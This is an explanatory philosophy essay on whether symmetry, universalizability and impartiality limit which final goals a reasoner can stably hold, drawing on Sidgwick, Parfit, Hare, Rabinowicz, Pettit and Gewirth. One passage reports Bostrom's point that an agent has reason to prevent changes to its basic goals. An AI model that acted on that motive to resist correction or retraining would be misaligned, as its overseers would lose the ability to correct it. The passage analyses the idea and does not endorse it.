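# Do Symmetry and Impartiality Limit Which Goals a Reasoner Can Stably Hold?

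## Goals, stability and symmetry

In the philosophy of practical reason, symmetry is the idea that positions which differ in no relevant way deserve the same treatment, whether those positions are people, moments, places or points of view. Most human goals depart from this idea to some degree. People care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, and more about tonight's dinner than about one ten years away, even though they know that strangers feel pain and that the distant dinner will one day be tonight's. Can someone who understands that their own position is one among many go on caring only about themselves, or only about today?

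In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) compared impartiality between people with impartiality between times. He thought it self-evident that we should not care less about a moment merely because it comes later. He thought it equally self-evident that, from what he called the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. People ask the utilitarian, who wants the greatest happiness of everyone, why anyone should give up their own happiness for another's, but they seldom ask the egoist, who wants only his own happiness, why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Sidgwick saw no good reason to exempt the egoist from this question. In a modern version of the puzzle, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on altruism, a man of twenty who saves for his retirement is providing for someone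 quite different from himself, so it is unclear why this counts as self-interest.

### Invariance

Suppose Maya prefers tea to coffee at home, and still prefers tea when both drinks are at the office. Her preference is invariant under the change of place, which means that making this change to every option doesn't change her ranking. If she preferred tea at home and coffee at the office, her preference would not be invariant, but nobody would think she was confused.

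Economists use a general form of the same definition. A preference relation, in their sense, ranks every pair of options (it is complete) and never runs in a circle (it is transitive). Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, take a set of transformations, each of which turns every option into some option. They call a preference invariant if, for every transformation ω in the set and all options x and y,

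x ≽ y if and only if ω(x) ≽ ω(y),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Several standard axioms of decision theory have this form. Symmetries also combine: a ranking that survives each of two changes survives doing one after the other.

Invariance is a stronger requirement than consistency, as an example from Caradonna and Chambers shows. Suppose someone eats one fruit a day and chooses between menus that never end. Their preference over menus is stationary if delaying any two menus by a day and adding the same fruit to the start of both never changes which one is preferred. Now suppose one option continues with menu x after the first day and the other with menu y. If the first-day fruits are an apple and a banana, this person picks the option that continues with x, whichever fruit it starts with. If the fruits are cherries and a dragonfruit, they pick the option that continues with y.

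These choices contain no circle, so some complete and transitive ranking fits them. No stationary ranking does. A stationary ranking has to settle whether x or y is better taken alone. Say that y is at least as good as x. Then:

- apple-then-x beats banana-then-y (the person chose it);
- banana-then-y is at least as good as banana-then-x (by stationarity);
- banana-then-x beats apple-then-y (the person chose it);
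- apple-then-y is at least as good as apple-then-x (by stationarity).

Then apple-then-x would be better than itself, which is impossible, so x must be strictly better than y. But the same reasoning applied to the choices with cherries and dragonfruit shows that x cannot be strictly better than y. The eater is consistent but still breaks the symmetry. Anyone who thinks this eater has made a mistake needs a separate reason for requiring stationarity.

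### What it takes for a goal to be stable

A goal can be stable in three senses, and it may pass one test while failing another.

The least demanding requirement is consistency, which means the preferences that go with the goal at any one time must not contradict each other. The fruit eater meets this requirement.

A goal may also be stable in the sense that the later selves of the agent (anyone or anything that acts on goals) do not reverse it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) discusses a case that separates this kind of stability from consistency. The case comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. On Monday he will choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His Monday ranking is not circular,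 but when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as anyone would, and he would undo Monday's choice if he could.

In the most demanding sense, a goal is stable if the agent would keep it after learning every relevant fact and reasoning about it without error. A miser may hoard for fifty years without wavering, and no later self may ever reverse his goal, but perhaps only because he never asked himself what the money was for.

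Reversal and reflection are especially easy to confuse because agents often have a motive to protect their goals. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its basic goals. But it might also have a reason to change them, for instance by adopting a new basic goal of honouring its past commitments so that others will trade with it. An agent can have either reason whether or not its goals would stand up to scrutiny.

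### Final goals, and goals that refer back to their holder

The goals at issue are final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. On one account of hunger, a hungry person wants food only as a means to feeling full. By contrast, a parent might save money so that the children will prosper long after the parent is dead. The parent will never enjoy the result and may not even feel confident of it, but wants the children's prosperity for its own sake.

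Favoring some people in practice is poor evidence of a partial final goal. Sidgwick thought everyone ought to aim at the good of all, but he also held that in practice each person should mostly look after a limited circle. An impartial agent can therefore spend nearly all her effort on her own family. Symmetry challenges her goals only if she wants her family's good for its own sake and more than she wants the same good for others.

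Goals can also be agent-relative or agent-neutral. Thomas Nagel drew this distinction for reasons in 1970, under other names, and Parfit later supplied the current terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of having a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The reason is agent-neutral if what counts is that the call would make *someone* happy, in which case phoning a stranger who would enjoy it just as much would be as good. It is agent-relative if it counts that she is *my* friend. Nagel's test is to write the reason as a general principle about any person p and check whether the condition mentions p. The condition "if the act will make p's friend happy" does, while "if the act will make someone happy" does not. A mention of p that records only that the act is open to p is trivial and does not count, because this is true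 of every reason to act.

The goal "that people prosper" is agent-neutral, while "that I prosper" is agent-relative because it refers back to whoever holds it. Utilitarianism is the standard example of an agent-neutral theory, and egoism of an agent-relative one. An agent-relative goal need not be selfish, since "that my children prosper" also refers back to its holder. Parfit distinguished the two kinds of theory by whether they give everyone the same aims (agent-neutral) or give different people different aims (agent-relative).

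### Ann and Ben

A very small world makes it possible to count what each symmetry takes away. Ann and Ben live for two days. Each has some level of well-being on each day, so four numbers describe everything that matters in a history of this world: A₁ and A₂ for Ann, B₁ and B₂ for Ben. Ann's goal is to make a weighted sum of them as large as possible:

V = p·A₁ + q·A₂ + r·B₁ + s·B₂

With no symmetry, all four weights are free. Any choice of them gives a consistent ranking, because ranking histories by a single number cannot produce a cycle.

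Symmetry between persons requires Ann's preferences to be invariant under a swap that gives Ben Ann's two days and gives Ann Ben's. If Ann strictly preferred some history to its swapped version, then by invariance she would also have to prefer the swapped version to the original, a contradiction. So she is indifferent between every history and its swap, which is possible only if p = r and q = s. This leaves two free weights, one for each day. If we also require symmetry between days, the same argument makes those two weights equal, leaving only one free weight.

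| Ann's goal | p (Ann, day 1) | q (Ann, day 2) | r (Ben, day 1) | s (Ben, day 2) | Symmetric between persons? | Symmetric between days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herself, first day only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Herself, both days | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Both people, first day only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Both people, both days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The same two questions, about persons and about times, organise the debate over theories of rationality. Brink (2012), in *Sidgwick and the rationale for rational egoism*, describes these as theories of how to allocate benefits and harms among persons and across time. Sidgwick's egoist has the weights in the second row, and his utilitarian has those in the fourth.

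Doubling the last weight changes no ranking, so only its sign matters, and the symmetries don't determine the sign. Ann would pass both tests even if she wanted everyone to be as wretched as possible on both days. The weighted sum is itself an assumption, since the goal of raising the lowest of the four numbers is just as symmetric between persons and between days. Symmetry also doesn't determine what the four numbers measure. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, calls neutrality between times a structural constraint that concerns how goods are distributed across a life and doesn't specify whether the good is pleasure, satisfied desire or achievement.

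The weights apply to well-being, not to bread, money or chances. Ann can weight today and tomorrow equally and still treat them differently in practice if a loaf would do her more good tomorrow, or if she might not live through the night. Brink counts such cases as applications of neutrality.

The table cannot show whether a goal refers back to its holder. In the second row, Ann's goal could be "that I prosper" or "that Ann prosper", and her conduct could be identical in either case. If it is "that I prosper" and Ben comes to hold the same goal, his weights are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the two may fight over every loaf. If it is "that Ann prosper", a Ben who shares it has the weights 1, 1, 0, 0 and works for Ann. Both goals are partial, but only "that I prosper" is agent-relative.

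The same is true of days. If Ann cares only about *today*, her weights on day one are those in the first row, and she will accept a loss of ten points tomorrow for a gain of one point now. On day two her weights are 0, 1, 0, 0, and she would reverse the trade if she could. If she instead cares only about *the first day*, whatever the current day is, she would never want to reverse it. Both versions of Ann rank histories the same way on day one, but only the second keeps that ranking on day two.

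So far we have imposed the symmetries on Ann from outside. The philosophical question is whether her own understanding should lead her to them, and a distinction from probability theory helps here. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, compare two people facing a coin toss. One knows nothing about the coin, which might even have two heads, while the other knows that it is perfectly fair. A probability of one half for heads fits both people, but only the second believes that the coin is symmetric. The first person's beliefs are symmetric without including that belief. If they are offered a bet on heads or the same bet on tails, the person who knows the coin is fair is indifferent, while the one who knows nothing about it is undecided.

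Ann may believe that she and Ben are alike in everything that affects how well a life goes. That is a belief about a symmetry in the world, and it takes an argument to get from it to a preference ranking that does not change when the two of them trade places. The swap proof also assumed that Ann ranks every pair of histories. If she can find no basis for comparing a history with its swap, she need not be indifferent between them, and a small bonus added to one side need not make her prefer it.

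### Two answers and three strengths of constraint

The debate about Ann has two opposing positions. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in his paper on the motives of artificial agents, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The convergence thesis is that sufficiently reflective reasoners arrive at the same final values.

Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still think that full reflection leads everyone to the same goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and full reflection may take more than that. He takes no stand on whether Parfit's Tuesday man is irrational, since his argument requires only that the man need not be stupid.

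The strongest limit a symmetry could place on goals is logical contradiction. Ann contradicts herself if she gives herself extra weight while accepting that her ranking must survive the swap, but not if she doesn't accept that requirement. Sidgwick saw that the case against the egoist depends on a similar commitment. An egoist who says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end gives an opponent nothing to argue from. If he adds that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, the opponent can reply that, from that point of view, it can be no larger a part of the good than anyone else's equal happiness.

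A weaker claim is that a goal can be irrational without being contradictory. David Hume's example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Schmidtz observes in *Reasons for Altruism* that a purely instrumental view of reason allows this preference. A critic who still finds it irrational must hold that ends as well as means can be unreasonable, and must explain what makes them so.

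The weakest claim is that reflective minds tend to drop partial goals. A single clear-headed egoist would refute the claim that egoism is contradictory, but would be only slight evidence against a tendency. Sidgwick believed that moral codes had moved towards a more enlightened concern for general happiness, partly because people came to understand the consequences of their acts better. But he blamed the faults of earlier codes at least as much on a lack of sympathy. He thought people in less civilized societies often saw what they were doing to others and felt little about it. The tendency could therefore be real among humans and absent in a reasoner that had the understanding without the sympathy.

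## Universalizability: judging like cases alike

Ann can keep giving herself extra weight without contradiction, as long as she never accepts that her ranking must still hold if she and Ben swap places. Some philosophers think she accepts something very like this as soon as she uses the word "ought". Suppose she says that Ben would be wrong to break a certain promise to her, but that she could break the same promise to him if only their roles were reversed and nothing else changed. Most people would think her reasoning had gone wrong. The example comes from *Richard Hare*, an online profile of the Oxford philosopher who tried to derive a whole moral theory from this idea.

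Ann has broken the principle of universalizability: whoever judges one case must judge alike every case with the same relevant features. For actions, it comes to this:

If A ought to do O in circumstances C, then every agent X ought to do O in circumstances C.

In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit (2000) allows C to include the agent's character, what other people are doing and the available consequences, but not the bare fact that the agent is A.

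The principle is closely linked to moral supervenience, the thesis that moral properties depend on non-moral ones, so two acts can't differ in rightness or wrongness without differing in some other way. Universalizability concerns the person judging the acts rather than the acts themselves. Anyone who accepts supervenience has to point to some further difference whenever she judges two acts differently. Supervenience alone might let Ann point to the fact that one of the agents is Ann, but universalizability requires a difference that she could describe without naming anybody.

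Universalizability still permits a wide range of goals. Someone who thinks that everyone, himself included, should torment cats judges like cases alike. As Pettit notes, a judgment may also apply to circumstances so specific that no other agent is ever likely to face them.

### What if everyone did that?

Universalizability doesn't require wanting everyone to do the same thing at once. In Pettit's example, a child is in trouble in the water. A bystander can think it right for anyone to swim out and help without thinking that everyone should, since a crowd of rescuers would get in each other's way.

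We can test whether an act is acceptable for anyone to do or for everyone to do. To test for universal applicability, we take each possible agent separately and check whether the act is acceptable when that agent does it, whatever others are doing, as when people ask, "How would you like it if somebody did that to you?" To test for universal practice, we check whether a world in which everybody does it would be acceptable, as when people ask, "What if everybody did that?"

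Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law is a test of universal practice. It requires us to act only on maxims that we can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it always includes their reason for acting (Rivera 2000, *Moral Principles and Agreement*).

In one of Kant's cases, a man needs money and can get it only by falsely promising to repay a loan. His maxim is roughly "when I need money, I'll borrow it and promise to repay, knowing that I won't". If everyone acted on this maxim, lenders would stop trusting such promises, and nobody would treat "I promise to repay" as a promise any more. The man's plan depends on a lender taking his words as a promise, so in this world he couldn't even attempt it. He would have to will both that false promises work and that everyone makes them, which Kant called a contradiction in conception.

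The contradiction arises only if everyone makes the false promise. If lenders are trusting, one man can carry out his plan, so a critic who checks each agent separately has to find some other fault with it, such as the harm to the lender.

A maxim can also fail because the agent can conceive of it as a universal law but can't will it to be one. Kant thought this was true of never helping anyone. Someone who adopts this maxim is bound to need help one day, and he wouldn't get it in a world where nobody helps. This result depends on his needs as well as his maxim, since a being that never needed anything from anyone could will such a world without frustrating any of its ends.

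Tests of universal practice, which evaluate a rule by the results of everyone following it, go wrong when other people don't follow it. Complete pacifism passes, because a world of pacifists is peaceful, but a lone pacifist among violent people may be unable to defend anyone. Always driving on the left and always driving on the right both pass, though only the side everyone else already uses is safe. Some philosophers instead assume that 90% of people comply, but critics find that figure just as arbitrary.

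Readers of Kant also disagree about whose will matters. Rivera argues that John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas both read Kant's test as a test of what everyone could agree to. This fits Kant's account of justice, in which all duties are duties to others, but Rivera thinks it distorts Kant's ethics, which also includes duties to perfect oneself. On Rivera's reading, the borrower fails the test because he himself can't will the law, whatever his lenders would say.

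### Rules that fit only one person

Ann can technically satisfy universalizability by writing a rule around a description that only she fits. Suppose her rule is that anyone born in a hailstorm with a crescent-shaped mark on the left knee may keep every loaf. The rule names nobody, but only Ann fits it. The same trick works against Kant's test. If the borrower limits his maxim to people with an equally rare birthmark, only he makes false promises even when everyone acts on the maxim, and lenders go on lending.

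Banning narrow rules won't help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare distinguished universal rules from general ones. A rule is universal if it refers to no individual, and it is more general the wider the class of agents or acts it covers. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "always tell the truth", but just as universal. Narrow rules are also often right. For example, a doctor may have good reason to give a drug only to patients with a rare combination of two diseases.

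So the problem with the birthmark must be that it isn't relevant, but the principle doesn't specify which features are relevant. Two people can both judge like cases alike and still disagree about whether race, kinship or the capacity to suffer makes cases unlike. Instead of using a list, Hare tested the rule on cases in which people's features are swapped. Ann's rule would also let Ben keep every loaf in an imaginary case where he has the birthmark and she doesn't. If she can't honestly want that, she doesn't accept the rule.

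In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applied this argument to a case of debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says only "I'll put A in prison", we may have no argument against him. If he says "I *ought* to put A in prison", he commits himself to a rule about creditors and debtors under which C ought to imprison B. B is unlikely to be willing to prescribe that. Hare thought the argument still worked if B owed nothing, because B's rule also covers the hypothetical case in which he is the debtor.

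### From "ought" to utilitarianism

The debt argument shows B that he has something to lose by his rule, but it doesn't settle how to weigh what he would lose against what he stands to gain. Hare took this on in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgments are universal. Whoever says he ought to do something to another person must say the same about every exactly similar case, including the imaginary one in which he is on the receiving end with the other person's body, character and desires.
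2. Moral judgments are prescriptive. To judge sincerely that someone ought to do a thing is to want it done, and this want overrides one's others.
3. Anyone who fully knows what he would want in the other person's place now has a preference, in the same direction and of the same strength, about what should happen in that imaginary case.
4. So all the conflicting preferences are now his own, and he settles the conflict as he would any other, by weighing them by their strength.
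5. The result is preference utilitarianism: he ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, taken together.

Hare's example is a driver who wants to move somebody else's bicycle to make room for his car. Suppose the driver's wish to move it has a strength of +5 and the cyclist's mild aversion has a strength of −2. When the driver fully imagines being the cyclist, he acquires a preference of −2 about what should happen in that case. One verdict has to cover both cases, and 5 − 2 = +3, so he ought to move the bicycle. If the cyclist's aversion were −8, the sum would be −3 and he ought to leave it alone. Hare compares this with a driver who owns both the car and the bicycle, and who moves the bicycle because that is less of a nuisance than not parking.

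The sums assume that the strengths of different people's preferences can be measured on one scale. Rabinowicz calls this assumption highly contentious, while Hare more or less took it for granted. If it and the rest of the argument hold, logic and knowledge of the facts alone would require a selfish person to give a stranger's wishes the same weight as her own, provided she is willing to talk about what she ought to do.

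Critics of the claim that moral judgments are prescriptive immediately objected that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't even try. Hare replied that such people either can't bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. Rabinowicz instead questions whether prescribing something is the same as preferring it. If they are different states of mind, the balance of someone's preferences needn't determine what he prescribes.

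### Does knowing what you want make me want it?

The argument depends heavily on its third step, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it was true because of what the word "I" means. In his view, when I call someone in an imagined case "I", I already take that person's side and so want their preferences satisfied. If he was right, nobody could fully understand another person's suffering and still be indifferent to the thought of undergoing it in that person's place.

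But a kind woman may know that she would want to hurt people if she were a sadist, without now wanting that desire to be satisfied. Rabinowicz concludes from examples like this that the principle needs qualifying. He suggests treating it as a requirement of rationality for people who trust their own preferences, not as a truth about concepts. But if Ann may disregard preferences that she considers corrupt, she needs a standard of corruption, which Hare's premises don't provide.

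A similar principle applies to beliefs. Someone who knows what she would believe in a hypothetical situation should already hold that belief conditional on the situation. Bas van Fraassen showed that a bettor who breaks this rule, and gives the situation some chance of arising, will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose her money. Rabinowicz once hoped for a similar argument about preferences, but he points out that I have zero chance of occupying exactly the position that someone else occupies now, so nobody can set up the bets.

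The Stanford Encyclopedia's article raises a more basic worry. Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo. According to Hare, someone who supposes that she is Napoleon must, within that supposition, give some weight to his winning. But if her being Napoleon is a possible situation like any other, it's hard to see how logic could require her to take a particular attitude towards it. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal, 2019) keeps a restricted version of the argument. Daskal thinks this version puts important constraints on moral judgments but doesn't establish utilitarianism on its own.

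### Preferences that never meet

Even if the driver acquires the cyclist's aversion, it needn't conflict with his wish to move the bicycle. The wish is about the actual street, and the aversion is about an imaginary street on which he is the cyclist. Moving the bicycle satisfies the wish and changes nothing on the imaginary street. Rabinowicz, who credits the point to G. F. Schueler and Ingemar Persson, calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

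The driver can't stop there if he wants to make a moral judgment, because the same verdict must apply to both streets. Hare proposed extending one of the two preferences to the other case and checking whether it outweighs the opposing preference. The wish to move the bicycle (+5) outweighs the aversion (−2), so the utilitarian answer is to move it.

With three people the method can fail. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher wants to cycle to his office on a beautiful day (+4), but John and Mary, two students waiting for him there, would rather he drove and arrived sooner (−3 and −2). The sum is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to drive. But when the teacher extends his preference to the case in which he is John, it outweighs John's −3, and when he extends it to the case in which he is Mary, it outweighs her −2. He never weighs it against the students' combined −5.

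Persson fixes this by having the teacher pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat the possibilities as equally likely, a device from the economist John Harsanyi. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he drives. But Hare wanted no pretence in moral reasoning, and Rabinowicz agrees that nobody who only pretended to accept the premises would really accept the conclusion.

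Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed another repair. The teacher has three preferences, (+4, −3, −2), and needs a uniform set, (x, x, x). He should change his preferences as little as possible, so he picks the x that brings the new set closest to the old one. If he measures closeness by ordinary Euclidean distance, he has to minimise

(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²

and the minimum is at the average, x = −1/3. This is negative, so again he drives.

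Rabinowicz's utilitarian result depends on squaring the differences. If he adds up their absolute sizes instead, the best x for three people is the middle value, not the average. Suppose the three strengths are +6, −1 and −1. The average is +4/3, which favours the act, as utilitarianism does, while the middle value is −1, which counts against it, as a majority vote would. Both ways of measuring the differences are impartial in Rabinowicz's sense, because neither result changes when the three positions trade places. He admits that he can't explain why the utilitarian answer should come from the squared measure in particular. So a reasoner could accept every role reversal that Hare asked for and still not be a utilitarian.

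Daniel Elstein suggested a version closer to Hare's. Each of the three preferences first becomes a moral consideration that applies to all three cases, and the teacher then adds up the considerations within each case, which gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Rabinowicz finds this less question-begging, but he doesn't know what justifies turning each preference into a moral consideration.

Zeno Vendler thought the whole problem was an illusion. He argued that when I imagine being John, I imagine this situation from John's perspective, not a different situation, so my preferences all concern the same situation and can conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this brings back the trouble with Conditional Reflection. That principle is appealing because people care about themselves, but John is somebody else. The teacher's preferences don't conflict if he imagines himself in John's place, and he needn't share John's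 preferences if he imagines John being John.

### Fanatics and people who opt out

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare conceded that a fanatic could escape his argument, because a fanatic is so devoted to an impersonal ideal that he would accept the same treatment himself. If B sincerely believes that debtors deserve a hard time, and that C should put him in prison too if he can't pay, then reversing the roles won't change his mind.

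Hare later replied that an ideal is a preference like any other, whose weight depends on its strength and on how many people share it. Suppose B's devotion to harsh treatment has a strength of +10, and each of three debtors dreads prison with a strength of −8. By Conditional Reflection, B acquires three aversions that add up to −24. If he still insists on prison, he isn't giving due weight to what he would want in their positions. In Hare's view, a person who lets his own ideals override the stronger desires of others is a kind of egoist.

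With a devotion of +30, B would win. Hare accepted that someone might really prefer going to prison to seeing debtors treated leniently, but he thought it unlikely. The reply to the milder fanatic relies on the disputed steps about acquiring and weighing other people's preferences. If B regards the debtors' dread as self-pity, he will dismiss it as the kind woman dismissed the sadist's wishes.

Hare allowed that anyone can also escape the constraints of morality more simply, by declining to make moral judgments. B can put A in prison without claiming that he ought to. So Hare could prove at most that a partial goal is hard to defend in moral terms, and someone who doesn't want to defend it can keep it. Alan Gewirth tried to rule out this escape by arguing that anyone who acts at all must respect the freedom and well-being of others.

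### Mackie's three stages

J. L. Mackie's three stages of universalization (1977) help to show how much Hare had added to the weak principle. Meilaender's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?* (1980) summarises the stages with Mackie's examples.

The first stage rules out treating people differently merely because they are different people. An ascetic who thinks he ought to forgo some indulgence can't also say it's fine for others. But a strong man can still endorse ruthless competition for everyone, because his rule mentions nobody by name.

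At the second stage, we imagine being in the other person's place with our own tastes and ideals. The strong man must now ask whether he would want a weak man's life in a world of ruthless competition. He may well say no, though he might say yes if he admires self-reliance enough.

At the third stage, we also take on the other person's preferences and ideals, as Hare required. The strong man's admiration for self-reliance no longer settles the question, because the weak man may not share it.

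Meilaender thinks that only the first stage could plausibly belong to the logic of moral language, and that the third is a substantive moral position. In *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), his reply to Mackie, Hare found it mysterious that critics who believe in everyone's right to equal concern object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests. This may embarrass those critics, but it gives the strong man no reason to believe in equal concern.

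Meilaender thinks even the first stage covers only some duties, such as the duty not to kill. Captain Oates walked out of his tent in the Antarctic to die. W. D. Hudson, defending Hare, thought that if Oates believed he ought to go, he must have thought anyone in his position blameworthy for staying. Meilaender doubts this, because a person can see a sacrifice as right for himself, as part of the life he has chosen, without demanding it of others. But if Oates had killed his companions to make his food last longer, we would condemn him, and anyone else who did the same, whatever their ideals.

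A defender of universalizability can reply that Oates's ideals and commitments are among the relevant features, so his judgment applies to anyone who shares them. Meilaender grants that Oates might have thought so. This reply preserves the principle, but then which cases count as alike depends on the agent's own ideals.

### Everyone for themselves

"Everyone ought to pursue their own interest" names no one and treats all agents alike, so it passes the weak test. Universalizability requires an egoistic Ann only to judge Ben's favouritism as she judges her own, so she must grant that he ought to favour himself too. Unlike the swap between persons, it doesn't require her to weigh his days equally with hers.

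Philosophers disagree about whether she can consistently advocate this. Suppose one loaf is left. Her rule implies that Ann ought to take it and that Ben ought to take it. If "ought" works as Hare thought, she can't sincerely say both, because she would have to want each of them to get the only loaf.

Mackie (1976), in *Sidgwick's Pessimism*, thinks arguments of this kind fail. "Good" describes a thing on its own, while "good for" relates a thing to a person. The egoist can say without contradiction that the loaf is good for Ann if Ann gets it and good for Ben if Ben does, and that taking it is right for each of them. As Sidgwick saw, the argument works against the egoist only if she also says that her happiness is simply good, not just good for her. Mackie thinks she doesn't need to say this, and says that Mill, Moore, Hare and Nagel got this wrong.

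Mackie's defence shows that the egoist's beliefs are consistent, even though she often has reason not to advocate them. If Ann persuades Ben to look after himself, she may lose the loaf, so by her own standard she would often do better to keep quiet or to praise generosity.

### Pettit's challenge to non-consequentialists

Non-consequentialists, like egoists, have goals that refer back to themselves. They hold that each agent should follow certain patterns in her own life, such as keeping her promises, even if this results in less promise-keeping overall. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that best promotes some set of values overall. Pettit illustrates the difference with two kinds of pacifist. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second. The Quakers thought people must not be violent themselves, while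 a consequentialist pacifist like Russell can support a war that leaves less violence overall.

Pettit argues that universalizability pushes the Quaker towards Russell's position. When she judges that it's right for her to refrain from violence, she has a reason to prefer that she refrain. When she universalizes, she judges that it's right for anyone to refrain, so she also has a reason to prefer that anyone else refrain. Suppose she could get many others to give up violence by threatening it herself. Her two preferences would then conflict, and favouring the one about herself merely because it is about her would go against the spirit of universalizability. So it seems she should make the threat.

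She can escape if "right" shifts its reference from person to person, as "prudent" does. Pettit distinguishes two ways in which an agent A could universalize her judgment:

- for every X, it is right-for-A that X do O in C;
- for every X, it is right-for-X that X do O in C.

Only the version with "right-for-A" gives A a reason to want other people to comply. In the version with "right-for-X", she accepts that others have reasons like hers, but their reasons aren't reasons for her.

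Other philosophers have tried to keep the Quaker's position without changing what "right" means. James Dreier proposes that to approve of promise-keeping is to want to be a promise-keeper oneself. On this view, judging another person's act right needn't give anyone a reason to want it done. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling propose the form "each person ought to ensure that *she* does O", and deny that someone who accepts it has a reason to want others to succeed. Pettit answers that both proposals make rightness relative in much the same way and only move the relativity elsewhere.

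He may be right about that, but the weak principle doesn't force the Quaker to choose between relativity and threats. She can say that anyone who could end other people's violence by threatening some of their own should still refuse. That rule mentions no particular person and applies to every like case, including her own. Pettit can't get from the weak principle to consequentialism without his further premise that whoever judges an act right has a reason to want it done, no matter who does it. Dreier denies that premise.

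Pettit considers relativity a substantial drawback but doesn't claim that non-consequentialists can't accept it. If they do, they can no longer justify their acts to one another by appeal to values that everyone shares. They can only understand each other the way patriots of different countries do, by recognising that each has the same kind of attachment to a different country. Pettit adds that egoists can understand each other this way too.

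## Arguments from being an agent to respecting other agents

Hare's argument doesn't apply to a creditor who declines to make moral judgments. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find an argument that does, starting from action instead of moral language. If he was right, Ann can't escape Ben's claims as long as she acts at all, even if she makes no moral judgments.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

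Gewirth published the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it from the point of view of the person acting. In Ann's words, it runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, so I count that purpose as good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to have much chance of achieving them.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
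4. So other people ought not to interfere with my having them, which means that I have a right to them.
5. What entitles me to this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has this right.

"Good" here means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so even a burglar counts his burglary as good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food, shelter, and protection from theft and broken promises. It also includes things like education that increase what a person can do.

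Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. The argument is meant to prove that every rational agent must *think* that all agents have rights, or else contradict herself, not that anyone actually has them.

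Universalizability alone doesn't specify which features are relevant, but Gewirth had an argument for picking out agency, which also answers the birthmark trick. Suppose Ann says that she has the right only because of the crescent-shaped mark on her knee. Then she must grant that she would have no right without the mark. But if the earlier steps are sound, she has to claim the right as long as she acts, with or without the mark. Course notes from Pomona College (2021) give this proof with "American" and "male" as the examples.

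The most disputed step is from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "I have a right to them". Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* explains that the right is prudential at first, since Ann claims it only for the sake of her own purposes, and becomes moral only when she universalizes it. The Pomona notes give an argument by contradiction for why she must claim any right at all. If she denies that others ought not to interfere, then she accepts that they may, and so that it is permissible for her to lack freedom and well-being. This contradicts her earlier claim that she must have them.

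This is a contradiction only if "must" and "permissible" concern the same thing. Ann's "must" is about what her purposes require, while "permissible" is about what other people are allowed to do. A soldier in battle has to stay alive to achieve anything, and he can fight hard to survive without thinking the enemy ought not to shoot at him.

Bernard Williams attacked this step in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). As Beyleveld (2013) explains in *Williams' False Dilemma*, Williams agreed that if being an agent is enough to give Ann the right, it is enough to give it to Ben. But he denied that she has to claim the right in the first place, for three reasons:

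- Ann's need gives her a reason to resist interference, and Ben's need gives him one, but one person's reasons aren't automatically reasons for anybody else.
- If wanting freedom entitled Ann to it, she could also claim a right to succeed in each of her particular projects, because she wants that just as much.
- Ann doesn't have to choose between a rule that forbids interference and a rule that permits it. She can want others to leave her alone without laying down any rule.

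The point about rules undermines the proof by contradiction, which assumes that if Ann won't say others ought not to interfere, she must say they may.

Deryck Beyleveld, one of Gewirth's main defenders, accepts that these objections refute the argument Williams was discussing. But in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, he replies that it was Williams's own version of Gewirth's argument, in which Ann's claim rests on what she wants. Beyleveld rests her claim instead on the principle that if I need to do something to achieve my end, I ought to do it or give up the end. Someone who rejected this principle wouldn't understand what it is to pursue an end. Since every end requires freedom and well-being, Ann ought to defend hers, unless she is willing to let her ability to act suffer. This requirement applies to her because she is an agent, and a matching one applies to Ben because he is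 an agent. Beyleveld concludes that the two requirements have the same basis, so Ann and Ben must each treat the other's requirement as binding on themselves. He thinks this establishes Gewirth's principle without the disputed step from needs to rights.

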